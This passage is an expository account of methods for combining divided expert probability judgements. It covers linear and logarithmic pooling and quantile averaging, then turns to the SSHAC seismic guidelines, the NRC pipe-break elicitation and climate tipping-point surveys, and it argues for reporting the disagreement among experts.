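The weight a majority deserves also depends on how correlated the experts are. Suppose that four experts say 0.01 and two say 0.99, the analyst's prior is 0.5, and each answer taken alone has a likelihood ratio of ten in its favoured direction. If the experts are independent, the final odds are 10²/10⁴ = 1/100, or a probability of about 0.01. If the correlation is 0.9 within each camp, the four count as 1.08 independent experts and the two as 1.05, so the probability is about 0.48. This second calculation is only a rough guide because it borrows a formula for measurement errors. The linear pool gives 0.34 in both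 cases, which is too high if the experts are independent and too low if they are this correlated.

It is hard to know how dependent the experts are. According to *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, the combined distribution is quite sensitive to the assumed dependence, and a panel of six gives an analyst little data for estimating it. Hartley considers correlation one of the main reasons Bayesian methods are often impractical. Dietrich and List add that a full Bayesian treatment needs a probability for every possible set of answers in every possible state of the world, and it is unclear where these would come from or how a group could agree on them. An analyst who cannot estimate the correlation can usually still count the separate lines of reasoning, which is more informative on a split panel than counting the experts.

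### Averaging whole distributions

Experts often estimate a quantity instead of a probability, and each gives a distribution. Suppose six engineers estimate the pressure at which a vessel will burst. Three give bell curves centered at about 10 atmospheres and three at about 50, all with a standard deviation of 2 atmospheres.

The analyst can average the six experts' probabilities at each pressure, which is the linear pool again. The result has two peaks, at 10 and 50, with almost no probability between 20 and 40.

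The analyst can instead average the experts' quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies, so the median is the 50% quantile. Here the experts' medians of 10 and 50 average 30. The 5% quantiles average about 26.7 and the 95% quantiles about 33.3. The result is a single bell curve centred on 30, in a region that every expert considers practically impossible.

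Both methods give a mean of 30, but they lead to very different decisions. If the operator runs the vessel at 20 atmospheres, averaging probabilities gives a 50% chance that it will burst, because half the panel is sure it will. Averaging quantiles gives a chance of less than one in a million.

The methods also give different results when experts disagree less. In an example from Hartley, one expert spreads the probability evenly from 0 to 5 and another from 5 to 15. Averaging probabilities puts the middle half of the distribution between 2.5 and 10, and averaging quantiles puts it between about 4.4 and 8.1, a range half as wide.

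There is a good case for averaging quantiles. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, note that the linear pool can produce distributions that are too spread out. *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* shows that averaging quantiles always gives a narrower distribution than the linear pool, with the same mean, and supports the method with professional forecasts of inflation and economic growth. But economists who watch the same statistics probably give distributions that mostly overlap, so most of them consider a value in the middle plausible.

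Averaging quantiles does much worse on more varied questions. Cooke (2023), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, tested the methods on 49 expert studies by checking whether the true values fell between the stated quantiles about as often as they should have. Averaging quantiles failed the test in 28 studies at the 5% significance level. Averaging probabilities failed in only two studies with equal weights, and in three with weights based on the experts' tested accuracy. Averaging quantiles seems a bad idea for a split panel, because it favors the middle, which both camps reject.

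### Updating on new evidence

Suppose engineers now run a test, and all six experts agree that the result is ten times as likely if the shell will fail as if it will hold. The analyst could update each expert's probability and then pool them, or pool them and then update the pooled figure. A formula is externally Bayesian if both orders give the same result.

The log-odds average passes, giving the same result whether pooling or updating comes first. Pooling first gives even odds, which the test raises to 10 to 1, a probability of 0.91. Updating first changes the high camp's odds from 99 to 990 and the low camp's from 1/99 to 10/99, and the geometric mean of these is also 10 to 1. The results match because the weights add up to 1, so the evidence counts exactly once.

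The linear pool gives very different results depending on whether pooling comes before or after updating. Pooling first gives 0.91, as before. Updating first gives probabilities of 0.999 and 0.092, which average 0.55. Dietrich and List point out that someone could exploit such a difference by choosing when to disclose information.

The problem comes from keeping the weights fixed. Suppose the test result had a probability of 0.5 if the shell will fail and 0.05 if it will hold. Before the test, the high camp would have given this result a probability of about 0.50, and the low camp about 0.05. If the analyst multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave the result, then rescales, the high camp ends up with 90% of the weight. The linear pool is then 0.91, whether the analyst updates before or after pooling. An analyst who prefers the linear pool should therefore be ready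 to change the weights when a test result supports one camp.

### Properties that cannot go together

Unlike the log-odds average, the linear pool gives failure the same probability when the analyst splits it into more detailed outcomes, provided each camp's total probability of failure stays the same. Suppose the analyst asks whether the shell will fail early, fail late or hold. The high camp answers 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the low camp answers 0.001, 0.009 and 0.99. The camps' total probabilities of failure are still 0.99 and 0.01, so the linear pool still gives 0.50. But logarithmic pooling over the three outcomes lowers the probability of failure from 0.50 to 0.29, because the camps also disagree about the timing.

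Statisticians call the missing property marginalization. It means that adding up the pooled probabilities of early and late failure gives the same result as adding up each expert's probabilities and then pooling. Several theorems show that it is incompatible with external Bayesianity:

- Aczél and Wagner in 1980, and McConway in 1981, proved that when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools satisfy two conditions together. The pooled probability of each event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event, and if all the experts agree completely, the pool agrees with them.
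- Genest proved that, under certain regularity conditions, logarithmic pools are the only externally Bayesian formulas. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) gives one such condition, which is that the pooled value for an outcome depends only on that outcome and on the probabilities the experts gave it. Without such conditions there are others, as Dietrich and List note, including some whose weights vary with the experts' answers.
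- No formula has both properties, according to a result that *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) takes from O'Hagan and colleagues. The exception is a formula that copies one expert and ignores the rest, which trivially has both.

The conflict disappears for a single yes-or-no question, because there are no more detailed outcomes to add up. But few risk studies are limited to one such question.

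How much this matters is debatable. Lindley, and also Genest and Zidek, objected that a pooled distribution is not any one person's belief, so there is no reason to expect it to behave like one. Marginalization is not obviously desirable either. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes someone who asks two professors a serious question and also asks whether Richard Nixon was an extraterrestrial, to check whether they are eccentric. If either professor gives this a positive probability, the questioner will want to ignore that professor's other answers. A formula that pools the serious question on its own cannot use this information. But Dietrich and List observe that such a formula prevents an organiser from manipulating the result by adding or removing questions.

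Formulas also often fail to preserve independence. Suppose every expert thinks that two relief valves stick independently of each other. The high camp gives each valve a 0.99 chance of sticking, and the low camp gives each 0.01. The linear pool gives each valve a 0.50 chance, but the chance that both stick is (0.99² + 0.01²)/2 = 0.49, not the 0.25 that independence would require. Dietrich and List report that no linear pool preserves independence unless it copies one expert, and that the same is true of logarithmic and multiplicative pools in general.

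Linear pooling does not preserve independence, which is correct in this case because two valves of the same design would both fail if the metal seizes. Logarithmic pooling preserves independence here and gives 0.25, which would wrongly make the second valve look very worthwhile.

A more basic problem affects anyone who plans to average two experts they trust. In *No One Can Serve Two Epistemic Masters*, Gallow considers someone who would adopt either forecaster's probabilities after hearing only that forecaster, and would take a weighted average if the two differed. He shows that this person violates the laws of probability unless they are certain that the forecasts will be identical.

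The proof is short for equal weights. Call the forecasts A and B. Someone who has heard only A adopts A, but knows they will move to the average of A and B once they hear B. Their current probability must equal the average of what they expect it to become, so they must expect B to equal A on average. By the same reasoning, someone who has heard only B must expect A to equal B on average. The expected values of A², B² and AB are therefore all equal, so the expected value of (A − B)² is 0 and the forecasts are certain to be the same.

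An analyst who would have accepted 0.99 from the high camp alone, or 0.01 from the low camp alone, is therefore inconsistent if they settle on 0.50 when the camps disagree. The analyst has to decide in advance how far to trust each camp, and none of the formulas can derive this from the six answers alone.

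## Combining by facilitated judgement in seismic and pipe-break studies

No formula can decide how far to trust each camp, so someone has to make that judgement. In the 1990s, specialists in earthquake risk proposed giving that job to a named person, who would lead the experts' discussions and take responsibility for the combined result. A few years later, the NRC asked a panel how often reactor pipes break and combined the answers with a formula. In both fields, the method of combining the experts' answers had a large effect on the final estimates.

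### Two earthquake studies with different means

A seismic hazard curve gives the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed each of a range of levels. To calculate it, an analyst needs to know where earthquakes start, how large they get, how often they happen, and how quickly the shaking weakens with distance (attenuation). Large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States, so specialists disagree about all of this. The analyst therefore draws many curves, one for each set of assumptions, and summarises them with a mean or median curve.

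Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used expert judgement to estimate earthquake hazard for the NRC at 69 nuclear sites east of the Rocky Mountains, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) did the same for most of those sites. Both published their results in 1989, and the 1990 reactor study shows both sets of curves for Peach Bottom. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the two mean curves differed significantly at most sites, while the medians were much closer. Most people in the field suspected that the difference came from the procedures rather than the geology, but nobody found a completely satisfactory explanation.

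The procedures differed. Livermore interviewed its experts individually, and separately on earthquake sources and ground motion. EPRI put its earth scientists into teams to describe the sources, and for ground motion it used a weighted combination of models that its own analysts had developed.

Much of the suspicion fell on one of Livermore's five ground-motion experts, known in the documents only as Expert 5. One expert in five can largely determine the mean. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and one puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, and 96% of it comes from the high estimate.

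According to *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11 1991*, part of a Department of Energy (DOE) standard, Livermore had recognised by 1987 that Expert 5's input could dominate the upper fractiles of its results (the highest curves in the family), particularly at rock sites. Two critics, McCann and McGuire, also questioned how he had built his model, which used ground-motion data from the western states to predict shaking in the east. The highest curves pull the mean up, so he probably had a large effect on the mean at rock sites, though his dominance of the upper fractiles does not show what share of the mean he accounted for.

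Expert 5 can't have been the whole reason the two studies differed. Livermore later consulted its experts again, and DOE's *Seismic Hazard Position* (1992) reports that the draft results for the Savannah River Site, in South Carolina, had a significantly lower mean. Expert 5 had changed his model by then, but DOE judged that the change made little difference at deep-soil sites such as Savannah River. Most of the drop must have come from other revisions, such as a narrower range of uncertainty about ground motion. EPRI's mean was also doubtful, because its analysts may have understated the uncertainty about attenuation. Removing Expert 5 would have brought the two studies' results closer without showing that EPRI was right.

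The DOE needed a curve in the meantime. *An Interim Recommendation for DOE Use of the LLNL and EPRI Hazard Curves* proposed starting from the two medians, which were more consistent than the means, and adjusting upwards for the uncertainty that makes a mean higher than a median. The NRC adopted the new estimates for all 69 sites from Livermore's second round of interviews for its future work (Sobel 1994).

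### The four levels and the experts' roles

In 1993 the NRC, the DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), whose seven members wrote the 1997 recommendations. They decided not to investigate which study had been correct. They reviewed many earlier studies and concluded that the worst pitfalls were often procedural, and that outside reviewers found these harder to spot than technical mistakes.

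One of their two basic principles is that someone must own the result. An analyst who only averages other people's numbers doesn't count as an owner. The owner is called an "integrator" and may be one person or a small team. How much help the integrator gets depends on the level of the study.

| Level | Who evaluates the evidence | How they learn about rival views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One integrator | Reads the literature |
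| 2 | One integrator | Also contacts the people who hold those views |
| 3 | One integrator | Also brings them together to debate |
| 4 | A panel of experts, led by a "technical facilitator/integrator" | The panel questions advocates of each view, debates, and gives its own estimates |

One study can use different levels for different questions. In an example from Budnitz and colleagues, engineers are checking a large suspension bridge in Illinois, and the contentious question is how often very large earthquakes struck the region in prehistoric times. The sponsor pays for a Level 3 study of that question and a Level 1 study of everything else.

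The committee thought earlier studies had often gone wrong by confusing the roles experts play. A *proponent* argues for one hypothesis, as scientists normally do. A *resource expert* supplies particular knowledge, such as a geologist who has mapped the nearby faults. An *evaluator* considers all the hypotheses, including those of rivals, and says how credible each is. Members of a Level 4 panel must be evaluators, although the leader may ask one of them to act briefly as a proponent to explain a model.

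The aim at every level is to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of technically supportable interpretations. The committee meant the views that the wider community of specialists would hold if all of them had the panel's data and had heard its discussions. Nobody can poll this hypothetical community, so the committee's solution is to interview each panel member twice. In the first interview, experts give their own estimate and uncertainty. In the second, they estimate what the informed community would say, and an expert may well answer that most colleagues would give a higher figure than their own.

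Asking specialists to estimate the distribution of opinion in their field is more honest than treating six invited people as a random sample, but it also relies on a doubtful inference. Specialists know something about that distribution from reading their colleagues' papers and arguing with them at conferences. They still have to guess what their colleagues would think after discussions those colleagues never had.

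The NRC has since published further guidance on applying the 1997 recommendations. USGS's *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (2009) reviews experience from studies at the two highest levels.

### When the integrator may drop equal weights

Budnitz and colleagues prefer equal weights, mainly because nobody then has to say in front of a regulator which expert is best. But they set three conditions. The experts must be equally credible. They must be either independent, which is virtually impossible, or equally dependent on each other. The panel must be an unbiased sample of the community. Careful selection and long discussion are meant to create these conditions, and the integrator should check afterwards that they hold.

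The third condition fails if one of five experts holds a view that almost nobody outside the panel shares. Suppose the analyst adds four more experts, one agreeing with each of the other four panel members. The lone expert's view now deserves a weight of 1/9, and each of the other views 2/9. The committee describes a real study in which one expert was certain of earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five he would get a weight of 1/5. If he admits that he is the only one of a hundred specialists who would say this, the committee suggests that 1/100 is fairer.

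This lets the integrator call a view unrepresentative without calling it wrong. That is tactful, but it is also a weakness, because a view held by one specialist in a hundred may be correct. The committee calls someone an outlier only if their view is far from everyone else's and they cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. But the integrator and the rest of the panel, who already disagree with the view, judge whether the support is solid.

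In practice, the rule also affects high estimates more than low ones. The committee advises against spending time on an outlier whose weight hardly affects the result, and an unusually low estimate hardly affects a mean. In the invented panel above, replacing the fifth expert's 1 in 1,000 with 1 in 10 million would bring the mean to about 1 in 125,000, close to the other four experts' estimates. So integrators will mostly reduce the weight of experts who give high estimates, which can only lower the mean. Perhaps most high outliers deserve less weight, but an organisation assessing its plant's safety should be aware that the rule tends to lower the estimated risk.

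### Experts with incompatible models

When experts hold incompatible models, the committee prescribes a sequence of steps. The integrator first finds out what they disagree about, which might be a physical principle, a data set or the value of a parameter. The panel discusses the logic of the models before any numbers, and each expert must be able to explain an opponent's argument to that opponent's satisfaction. Each expert then assigns weights to all the models. If an expert's range of uncertainty is narrower than the spread of the panel's estimates, the integrator asks whether the expert really gives no credence to the estimates outside that range.

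The experts do not have to agree on which model is right. At the committee's ground-motion workshops, experts who had to name a single model still chose different ones after long discussion, but they gave very similar weights when they could spread them over all the models.

In the reactor study's case A12, three experts gave the shell's failure a probability of 1 and three gave it 0. All six answered as proponents. Suppose they had followed these rules and answered as evaluators, each giving 0.7 to their own side's model and 0.3 to the other's. Three would then say 0.7 and three 0.3, and the average would still be 0.50. But replacing one of the low experts with a high one would raise it only to 0.57, instead of 0.67. The reviewers' main complaint about the original figure was that it depended on who was on the panel, and the new figure would depend on that much less. However, a reader who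 saw only answers of 0.3 and 0.7 might think the physics was mildly uncertain, so the study would have to publish the weights on the models too.

If fixed weights seem artificial, the integrator may "weigh" the arguments instead. The committee imagines two experts who give different probability curves for some quantity because one finds a piece of evidence convincing and the other thinks it irrelevant. An equal-weight average, which the 1990 reactor study would have required, ignores why they disagree. The integrator might decide that the evidence is probably irrelevant at very low values of the quantity but can't be dismissed at moderate ones, and draw a combined curve that reflects this judgement. The experts then criticise the curve, the integrator may adjust it, and the report includes the original curves and everyone's reasons.

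This is a sensible way to use the experts' reasoning, but it is hard to reconcile with the committee's statement that the integrator is not a "super-expert" with the final say on the scientific merits, because deciding where disputed evidence applies is a scientific judgement.

### How often reactor pipes break

The NRC faced a different disagreement when it reconsidered its rules on loss-of-coolant accidents, in which a pipe or another part of the reactor's cooling system breaks and water escapes. The rules required emergency cooling systems to cope with a complete break of the largest pipe. The NRC wanted to know whether such breaks were rare enough to base the requirement on a smaller break. Robert Tregoning and Lee Abramson of the NRC and Paul Scott of Battelle, a research organisation, reported the results in the NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the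 Elicitation Process* (2008).

People are bad at estimating very small probabilities directly. The organisers therefore had analysts calculate frequencies for several "base cases", which were particular components under specified conditions, from operating records and models of how cracks grow. The panel members then estimated how many times more or less likely other breaks were than the base cases. They trained on almanac questions, answered in individual interviews, and could revise their answers after hearing each other's reasons. The study covered six sizes of break and three periods of a plant's life. The analysts calculated each member's total frequencies before combining them across the panel, so that each member's totals followed that person's own reasoning.

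The members largely agreed about what causes pipes to break, but their estimates varied widely. Members of the meltthrough panel, by contrast, disagreed about the mechanism itself.

The staff combined the numbers using the geometric mean, which for very small probabilities is practically the same as the log-odds average. They also tried the arithmetic mean and a mixture of the members' whole distributions. The NRC found that the choice of method affected the results more than anything else it varied, including the correction for overconfidence, and that the two alternatives gave significantly higher means and 95th percentiles. The invented five-member panels below show how large such differences can be. The figures are breaks per million years.

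| Five answers | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 1,000 | 208 | 10 | 25 |
| 0.1, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| 10, 10, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 604 | 1,000 | 158 |

With one high outlier, the arithmetic mean is about eight times the geometric mean. The real panel had outliers several orders of magnitude above the majority, so a gap at least this large would not be surprising.

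### The dispute over the geometric mean

Brothers (2005), an outside reviewer for the NRC, supported the geometric mean in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*. He thought a group estimate should reflect the majority while making some allowance for the minority, and that an arithmetic mean would let one person's estimate outweigh everyone else's. He also doubted that all the panel members knew the same amount about every question, which weakens the usual case for a plain average. He warned that overly cautious estimates might divert resources from where they would do more good.

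The staff defended their choice on similar grounds when they met a subcommittee of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in November 2007 (transcript, NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee*, 2007). Dennis Bley, a member, asked what it meant to say that the geometric mean was consistent with the study's objectives. Tregoning answered that the staff had wanted a best estimate, that the middle of the group's opinion best represented it, and that the geometric mean came close to the median. The chairman, George Apostolakis, who had also served on the earthquake committee, called this a tautology, though he accepted the geometric mean as one possible scheme. Another member, William Shack, suggested that the staff were in effect looking for a consensus. Tregoning replied that consensus had never been the goal, but agreed that the result had that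 effect.

Apostolakis had a point, because being near the median is a reason to use the geometric mean only if the median is the right target, and the staff had assumed that it was. The defence also depends on how the panel's estimates are distributed. In the last row of the table, where the panel is split, the geometric mean is less than a sixth of the median and matches no expert's estimate.

How to combine the estimates depends on what the result is for. The geometric mean is a reasonable description of typical opinion on this panel, but a risk calculation needs the expected number of breaks. If the analyst thinks each of five experts is equally likely to be right, and one estimates 1,000 breaks per million years, that estimate alone contributes 200 to the expected number, however far it is from the others. An analyst who considers the fifth expert less credible can give them less weight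 and say so. The geometric mean reduces that expert's influence without anyone having to explain why. Brothers's worry about wasted resources is legitimate, but it concerns how cautious the rule should be, and the regulator should decide that openly after seeing the estimates.

The staff also argued that the geometric-mean results were generally consistent with operating experience and earlier estimates. This is useful support for the results on small leaks, which happen often enough to count, but much weaker support for the results on the largest pipes, where the NRC most needed expert judgement.

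The NRC declined to recommend one set of frequencies for every purpose. Its staff said they had considered the results of all the methods when choosing the new break size, rather than relying on the summary figures alone. The commissioners also agreed with the advisory committee that the new rule should include more defence in depth, or extra layers of protection in case one fails. This was sensible, though it leaves other users of the study to choose a method themselves.

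### What facilitation adds and what it costs

The clearest benefit of facilitation is that it exposes unintended disagreements. At the earthquake committee's workshops, separating the sources of disagreement showed that several were only misunderstandings, and one participant was astonished at how much everyone agreed by the end. Brothers thought more discussion might have made the pipe-break panel's answers more consistent too, although he found the research on group interaction confusing and often contradictory.

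There is less evidence that facilitation makes estimates more accurate. The people who reported the workshops' success had designed the procedure, and in 1997 nobody had yet carried out a full Level 4 study with a facilitator of the kind they proposed. Agreement among people who have spent several days together is also weak evidence that they are right. A National Academies panel that reviewed the recommendations thought their most important message was that good results depend on choosing experts wisely and leading their discussions skilfully, which is true but hard to specify in a procedure.

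The committee hoped that its method would keep estimates stable for five to ten years unless significant new information appeared. Estimates for the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee show how much that exception matters. The 1994 Livermore estimates gave a peak acceleration of about 0.28 g (28% of the acceleration due to gravity) for shaking with a mean frequency of once in 10,000 years. A 1998 study gave about 0.45 g, mainly because it added a new earthquake zone near the plant, according to the NRC's *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates*.

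Facilitation is also slow. For ground motion alone, the committee expected at least two workshops of two or three days each, several months of preparation for each, and about a month of further work with individual experts. Partly for this reason, it recommended a single integrator for most questions.

Pressure to conform is a more serious problem. Budnitz and colleagues warn against forcing agreement, and they want the leader to challenge ranges that look too wide as well as too narrow. But much of the procedure pushes experts towards the middle, because they see everyone else's estimates and have to justify giving no credence to a rival model. Under rules for the Yucca Mountain earthquake study that the committee quotes with approval, the organisers could consider removing an expert who supported a single theory "to the exclusion of all others". This is reasonable if the expert is merely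 stubborn, but sometimes one theory is right, and an expert who can see this would have to pretend to be unsure or risk being removed.

The result also depends heavily on the integrator, who has the main role in choosing the experts, leads their debates, decides whether to weight them equally and draws the final curve. The committee's main safeguard is peer review from the start of the project, though it admits that such long involvement may cost reviewers their objectivity. A formula, once chosen, gives the same answer whoever applies it. To measure the integrator's influence on a facilitated result, a sponsor would need to repeat the process with the same experts and a different integrator, then compare the curves.

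## Reporting the disagreement instead of one number

A facilitated study ends with a combined curve that someone must take responsibility for. Some analysts think the answers of a deeply divided panel should not be combined, and that the report should instead show what each expert said and why. Others combine the answers but report the result as a range, so that readers can see how little the panel agrees.

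### The case against combining

David Keith and Granger Morgan have run several elicitations of climate scientists together, and both are wary of combining the answers. Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, urged caution, and Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, generally prefers to display the range of opinion. For experts who hold incompatible causal models, the argument goes roughly like this:

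1. Organisers choose a panel to cover the main schools of thought, not to sample the profession, so the share of the panel that holds a view is not the probability that the view is right.
2. If the experts' models are incompatible, at most one of them is right.
3. A distribution that mixes the models may therefore match nobody's judgement.
4. An analyst who feeds the mixture into a further calculation may get results that every expert would reject.
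5. The report should therefore give each expert's answer separately.

The premise about sampling repeats Meyer and Booker's point and is hard to dispute. "The route to scientific truth is not a matter of voting," wrote Zickfeld, Levermann and colleagues (2007) in *Expert judgements on the response of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, a study that both Keith and Morgan worked on. But the premise rules out only weights based on how many experts favor each model. An analyst can still give one model 70% because its past predictions have held up.

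In the reactor panel's case A12, the mixture matches no member's judgement. Someone outside the panel can still reasonably hold a probability of 0.50 when no member does, just as a juror can be unsure after hearing two witnesses contradict each other. But the analyst should not call that figure the experts' opinion.

Morgan's firmest advice is that analysts should not combine experts' distributions as inputs to a non-linear model (one in which doubling an input need not double the result). This is too strict for a single input. The linear pool keeps both camps' values, as it did for the pressure at which a vessel bursts, so the calculation still includes the dangerous one.

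Even the linear pool can give misleading results when a model has several inputs. Suppose the harm from an accident is the amount of material released multiplied by the number of people it reaches. One expert expects a release of 10 units that reaches 1,000 people, and the other expects 1 unit that reaches 10,000, so they agree that the harm is 10,000. An analyst who pools each input separately gets an average release of 5.5 units and an average of 5,500 people. If the model then treats the two inputs as independent, the expected harm is 30,250, about three times what either expert believes. Analysts can avoid this by running the whole model once for each expert and comparing the results. The analysts in the pipe-break study did something similar when they calculated each member's totals before combining them.

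Analysts who report each expert's answer separately still need numbers, because experts can mean different things by the same word. Morgan describes an exercise in which members of the executive committee of the US Environmental Protection Agency's Science Advisory Board assigned probabilities to words proposed for the agency's cancer guidelines. The lowest probability that a member would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude across the group, and some members called probabilities "likely" that others called "not likely". A report that said "some experts think failure likely and others do not" could therefore describe a panel whose members all agree on the probability of failure.

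Another option is to ask each expert how likely each rival model is to be correct. Morgan points to work by John Evans and others on the cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde, in which health experts used probability trees to make this judgment about several models of the biology. Readers can then see whether two experts disagree about which model is right or about what a given model implies, which a single number from each expert would not show.

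### What a decision implies about the weights

The usual objection is that someone has to make a decision, and any decision implies weights for the experts, even if nobody writes the weights down. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) collected experts' judgements separately in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, but still thought decision analysis required some aggregation.

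A decision may require only a rough weighting of the experts. Suppose a company can spend 20 to prevent a possible loss of 100. If it cares only about expected cost, it should pay whenever the probability of the loss is above 0.2. One camp of experts, the high camp, puts that probability at 0.99, and the other puts it at 0.01. If the company gives the high camp a weight of w, its own probability is 0.01 + 0.98w, which passes 0.2 when w is about 0.19. Whether or not the company pays, its choice implies a judgment about whether the high camp deserves at least about 19% of the weight.

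The reply is right, but a decision only commits the company to giving the high camp more or less than 19% of the weight. People who disagree about whether the high camp deserves 40% or 70% can still agree to pay. If the low camp said 0.3 instead of 0.01, paying would be worthwhile on every expert's estimate, and the company would not need weights. The choice may also reflect something other than the experts' credibility. A company that could not survive a loss of 100 might pay even if it gave the high camp only 5%.

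Keith and Morgan's advice is easier to accept as a division of labour between the analyst and the decision-maker. The analyst reports each answer and the weight at which the decision changes, and the decision-maker judges whether their own weight is above or below it. An analyst who reports only the average has made that judgement for them, usually by choosing which experts to invite.

### Twelve experts on the Atlantic circulation

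The Atlantic overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. Zickfeld and colleagues asked 12 leading climate scientists what global warming would do to it. They spent two years developing a 60-page interview protocol, tested it on a senior scientist, and sent it to the experts about two weeks before their interviews. Two of the authors visited each expert between July and September 2004 for an interview that generally lasted five to seven hours. The interviewers asked for extreme values first and best estimates last.

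One of the 12, Stefan Rahmstorf, was also a co-author who had helped design the protocol and choose the experts. He gave his answers before seeing anyone else's, so he could not have copied them, but the questionnaire may still have reflected his own view of the problem.

The interviewers asked for the probability that a collapse would happen, or become irreversible, by 2100 at different levels of warming. Three experts called it impossible, eight gave a probability above zero, and one did not answer. At 2 °C of warming, four experts gave at least 5%. At 4 °C, three gave at least 40%. At 6 °C, six gave at least 10%, and four of those gave at least 50%, including two who gave 90%.

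This panel was less cleanly split than the reactor panel. At 6 °C, some answers were at or near each end of the probability scale, but several were in between. An equal-weight average of the eleven answers would be between about 27% and 44%, far from the three experts who answered zero and the two who answered 90%.

The interviews also recorded the experts' reasons, which an average would have lost. Expert 12, who thought a collapse impossible, expected stronger winds to draw more heat out of the ocean and saltier water to arrive from the tropics, both of which would help sustain the circulation. Expert 9 thought a collapse was as likely as a recovery even if carbon dioxide only doubled, although most models showed a recovery. He distrusted the models because they poorly represented the sinking of water in the Nordic Seas and the response of the Greenland ice sheet. The two experts disagreed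 partly about the ocean and partly about how far to trust computer models, and these disagreements need different remedies.

Even experts who gave similar answers could mean different things. Experts 2 and 4 both thought a permanent collapse was the most likely result of quadrupled carbon dioxide. Expert 4 expected the Arctic sea ice to disappear, leaving a stable surface layer and a shallow reversed circulation in the Nordic Seas. Expert 2 expected the circulation to decline gradually as the climate warmed, with deep water forming in the south instead. Zickfeld and colleagues explain that a gradual decline would probably not cause net cooling in the North Atlantic region, whereas a sudden collapse into a second stable state might. A government planning for colder winters might therefore need to know which kind of collapse each expert expected, as well as its probability.

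The individual judgements were very different from the model results of the time. In a comparison of 11 climate models, the circulation did not collapse in any of them within 140 years when carbon dioxide was quadrupled. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a consensus review by the United Nations' climate science panel, called a slowdown during the century very likely and gave an average reduction of 25% across the models. Zickfeld and colleagues warn that consensus reviews may understate uncertainty, and their results support this. Several experts gave a collapse a substantial probability because of processes they thought the models left out or handled badly.

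Reporting each expert's answers separately also exposes individual mistakes. When the interviewers compared answers to related questions, they found that experts 4 and 7 had given a much lower probability that the circulation would have collapsed by 2100 than that it would have collapsed or passed the point of no return. Both answers can be right if a collapse takes decades to finish, but when the interviewers asked expert 4 to explain, he could not readily reconstruct his reasoning. This is a reason for caution about relying on a single expert's curve.

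### Probability intervals

Some experts cannot honestly give a single probability, so Kriegler and colleagues let them give a lower and an upper one. An expert who answers 0.1 to 0.6 would pay any price below 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the event happens, would sell that bet at any price above 60 cents, and would do neither in between. Experts can express complete ignorance by answering 0 to 1, which they could not do with a single answer of 0.5.

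The survey ran from October 2005 to April 2006 and used an interactive computer questionnaire. It asked about seven possible "tipping points", where a small further warming could cause a large change. The experts judged two of these, a dieback of northern forests and a decline in the ocean's uptake of carbon, to be more speculative, and the main results cover the other five:

- a near-shutdown of the Atlantic circulation
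- the melting of the Greenland ice sheet
- the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet
- dieback of the Amazon rainforest
- a shift to more persistent El Niño conditions in the Pacific

Of the 52 participants, 43 gave probabilities. They considered three warming ranges up to 2200 and could choose the events they knew about.

The intervals were wide and differed greatly from expert to expert. A third of them covered at least half the range from 0 to 1, and several covered nearly all of it. Even so, under the highest warming, most of the experts put their lower bound for each of the five events above about 0.1, and most put it above about 0.5 for Greenland and the Amazon. Kriegler and colleagues calculated that the chance of triggering at least one of the five was no less than 0.16 if the world warmed by 2 to 4 °C from its level in 2000, and no less than 0.56 if it warmed by more than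 4 °C. A policymaker can use these lower bounds without knowing where in the interval the true probability lies.

On El Niño, the experts tended to split into two groups at higher levels of warming. Two experts relied on comparisons of many models, which showed no consistent trend. Others assumed that persistent El Niño conditions would become more likely, as they did in the models that best reproduced the present tropical Pacific. The groups apparently disagreed about whether to trust all the models or only the best ones, a narrower question that is easier to resolve than how the Pacific will change. *The odds of tipping*, a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, suggests a different source of disagreement about West Antarctica. Recent findings that inland glaciers had sped up after ice shelves broke apart may have prompted some of the higher estimates.

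Kriegler and colleagues summarised each event by averaging the lower probabilities, and separately the upper probabilities, from the experts who rated their own expertise on it highest. They doubted that equal weights can represent ignorance about who is right, so they also let each weight vary by 50% or by 100% around its equal share. The results below show the effect of varying the weights this way for the panel of six with three answers of 0.99 and three of 0.01.

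| How far each weight may vary | Lowest combined probability | Highest combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| By 50% | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| By 100% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If all six experts had said 0.5, the result would be 0.50 in every row. The table therefore distinguishes a split panel from an undecided one using only weighted averages. The choice of 50% or 100% is arbitrary, but an analyst can show both.

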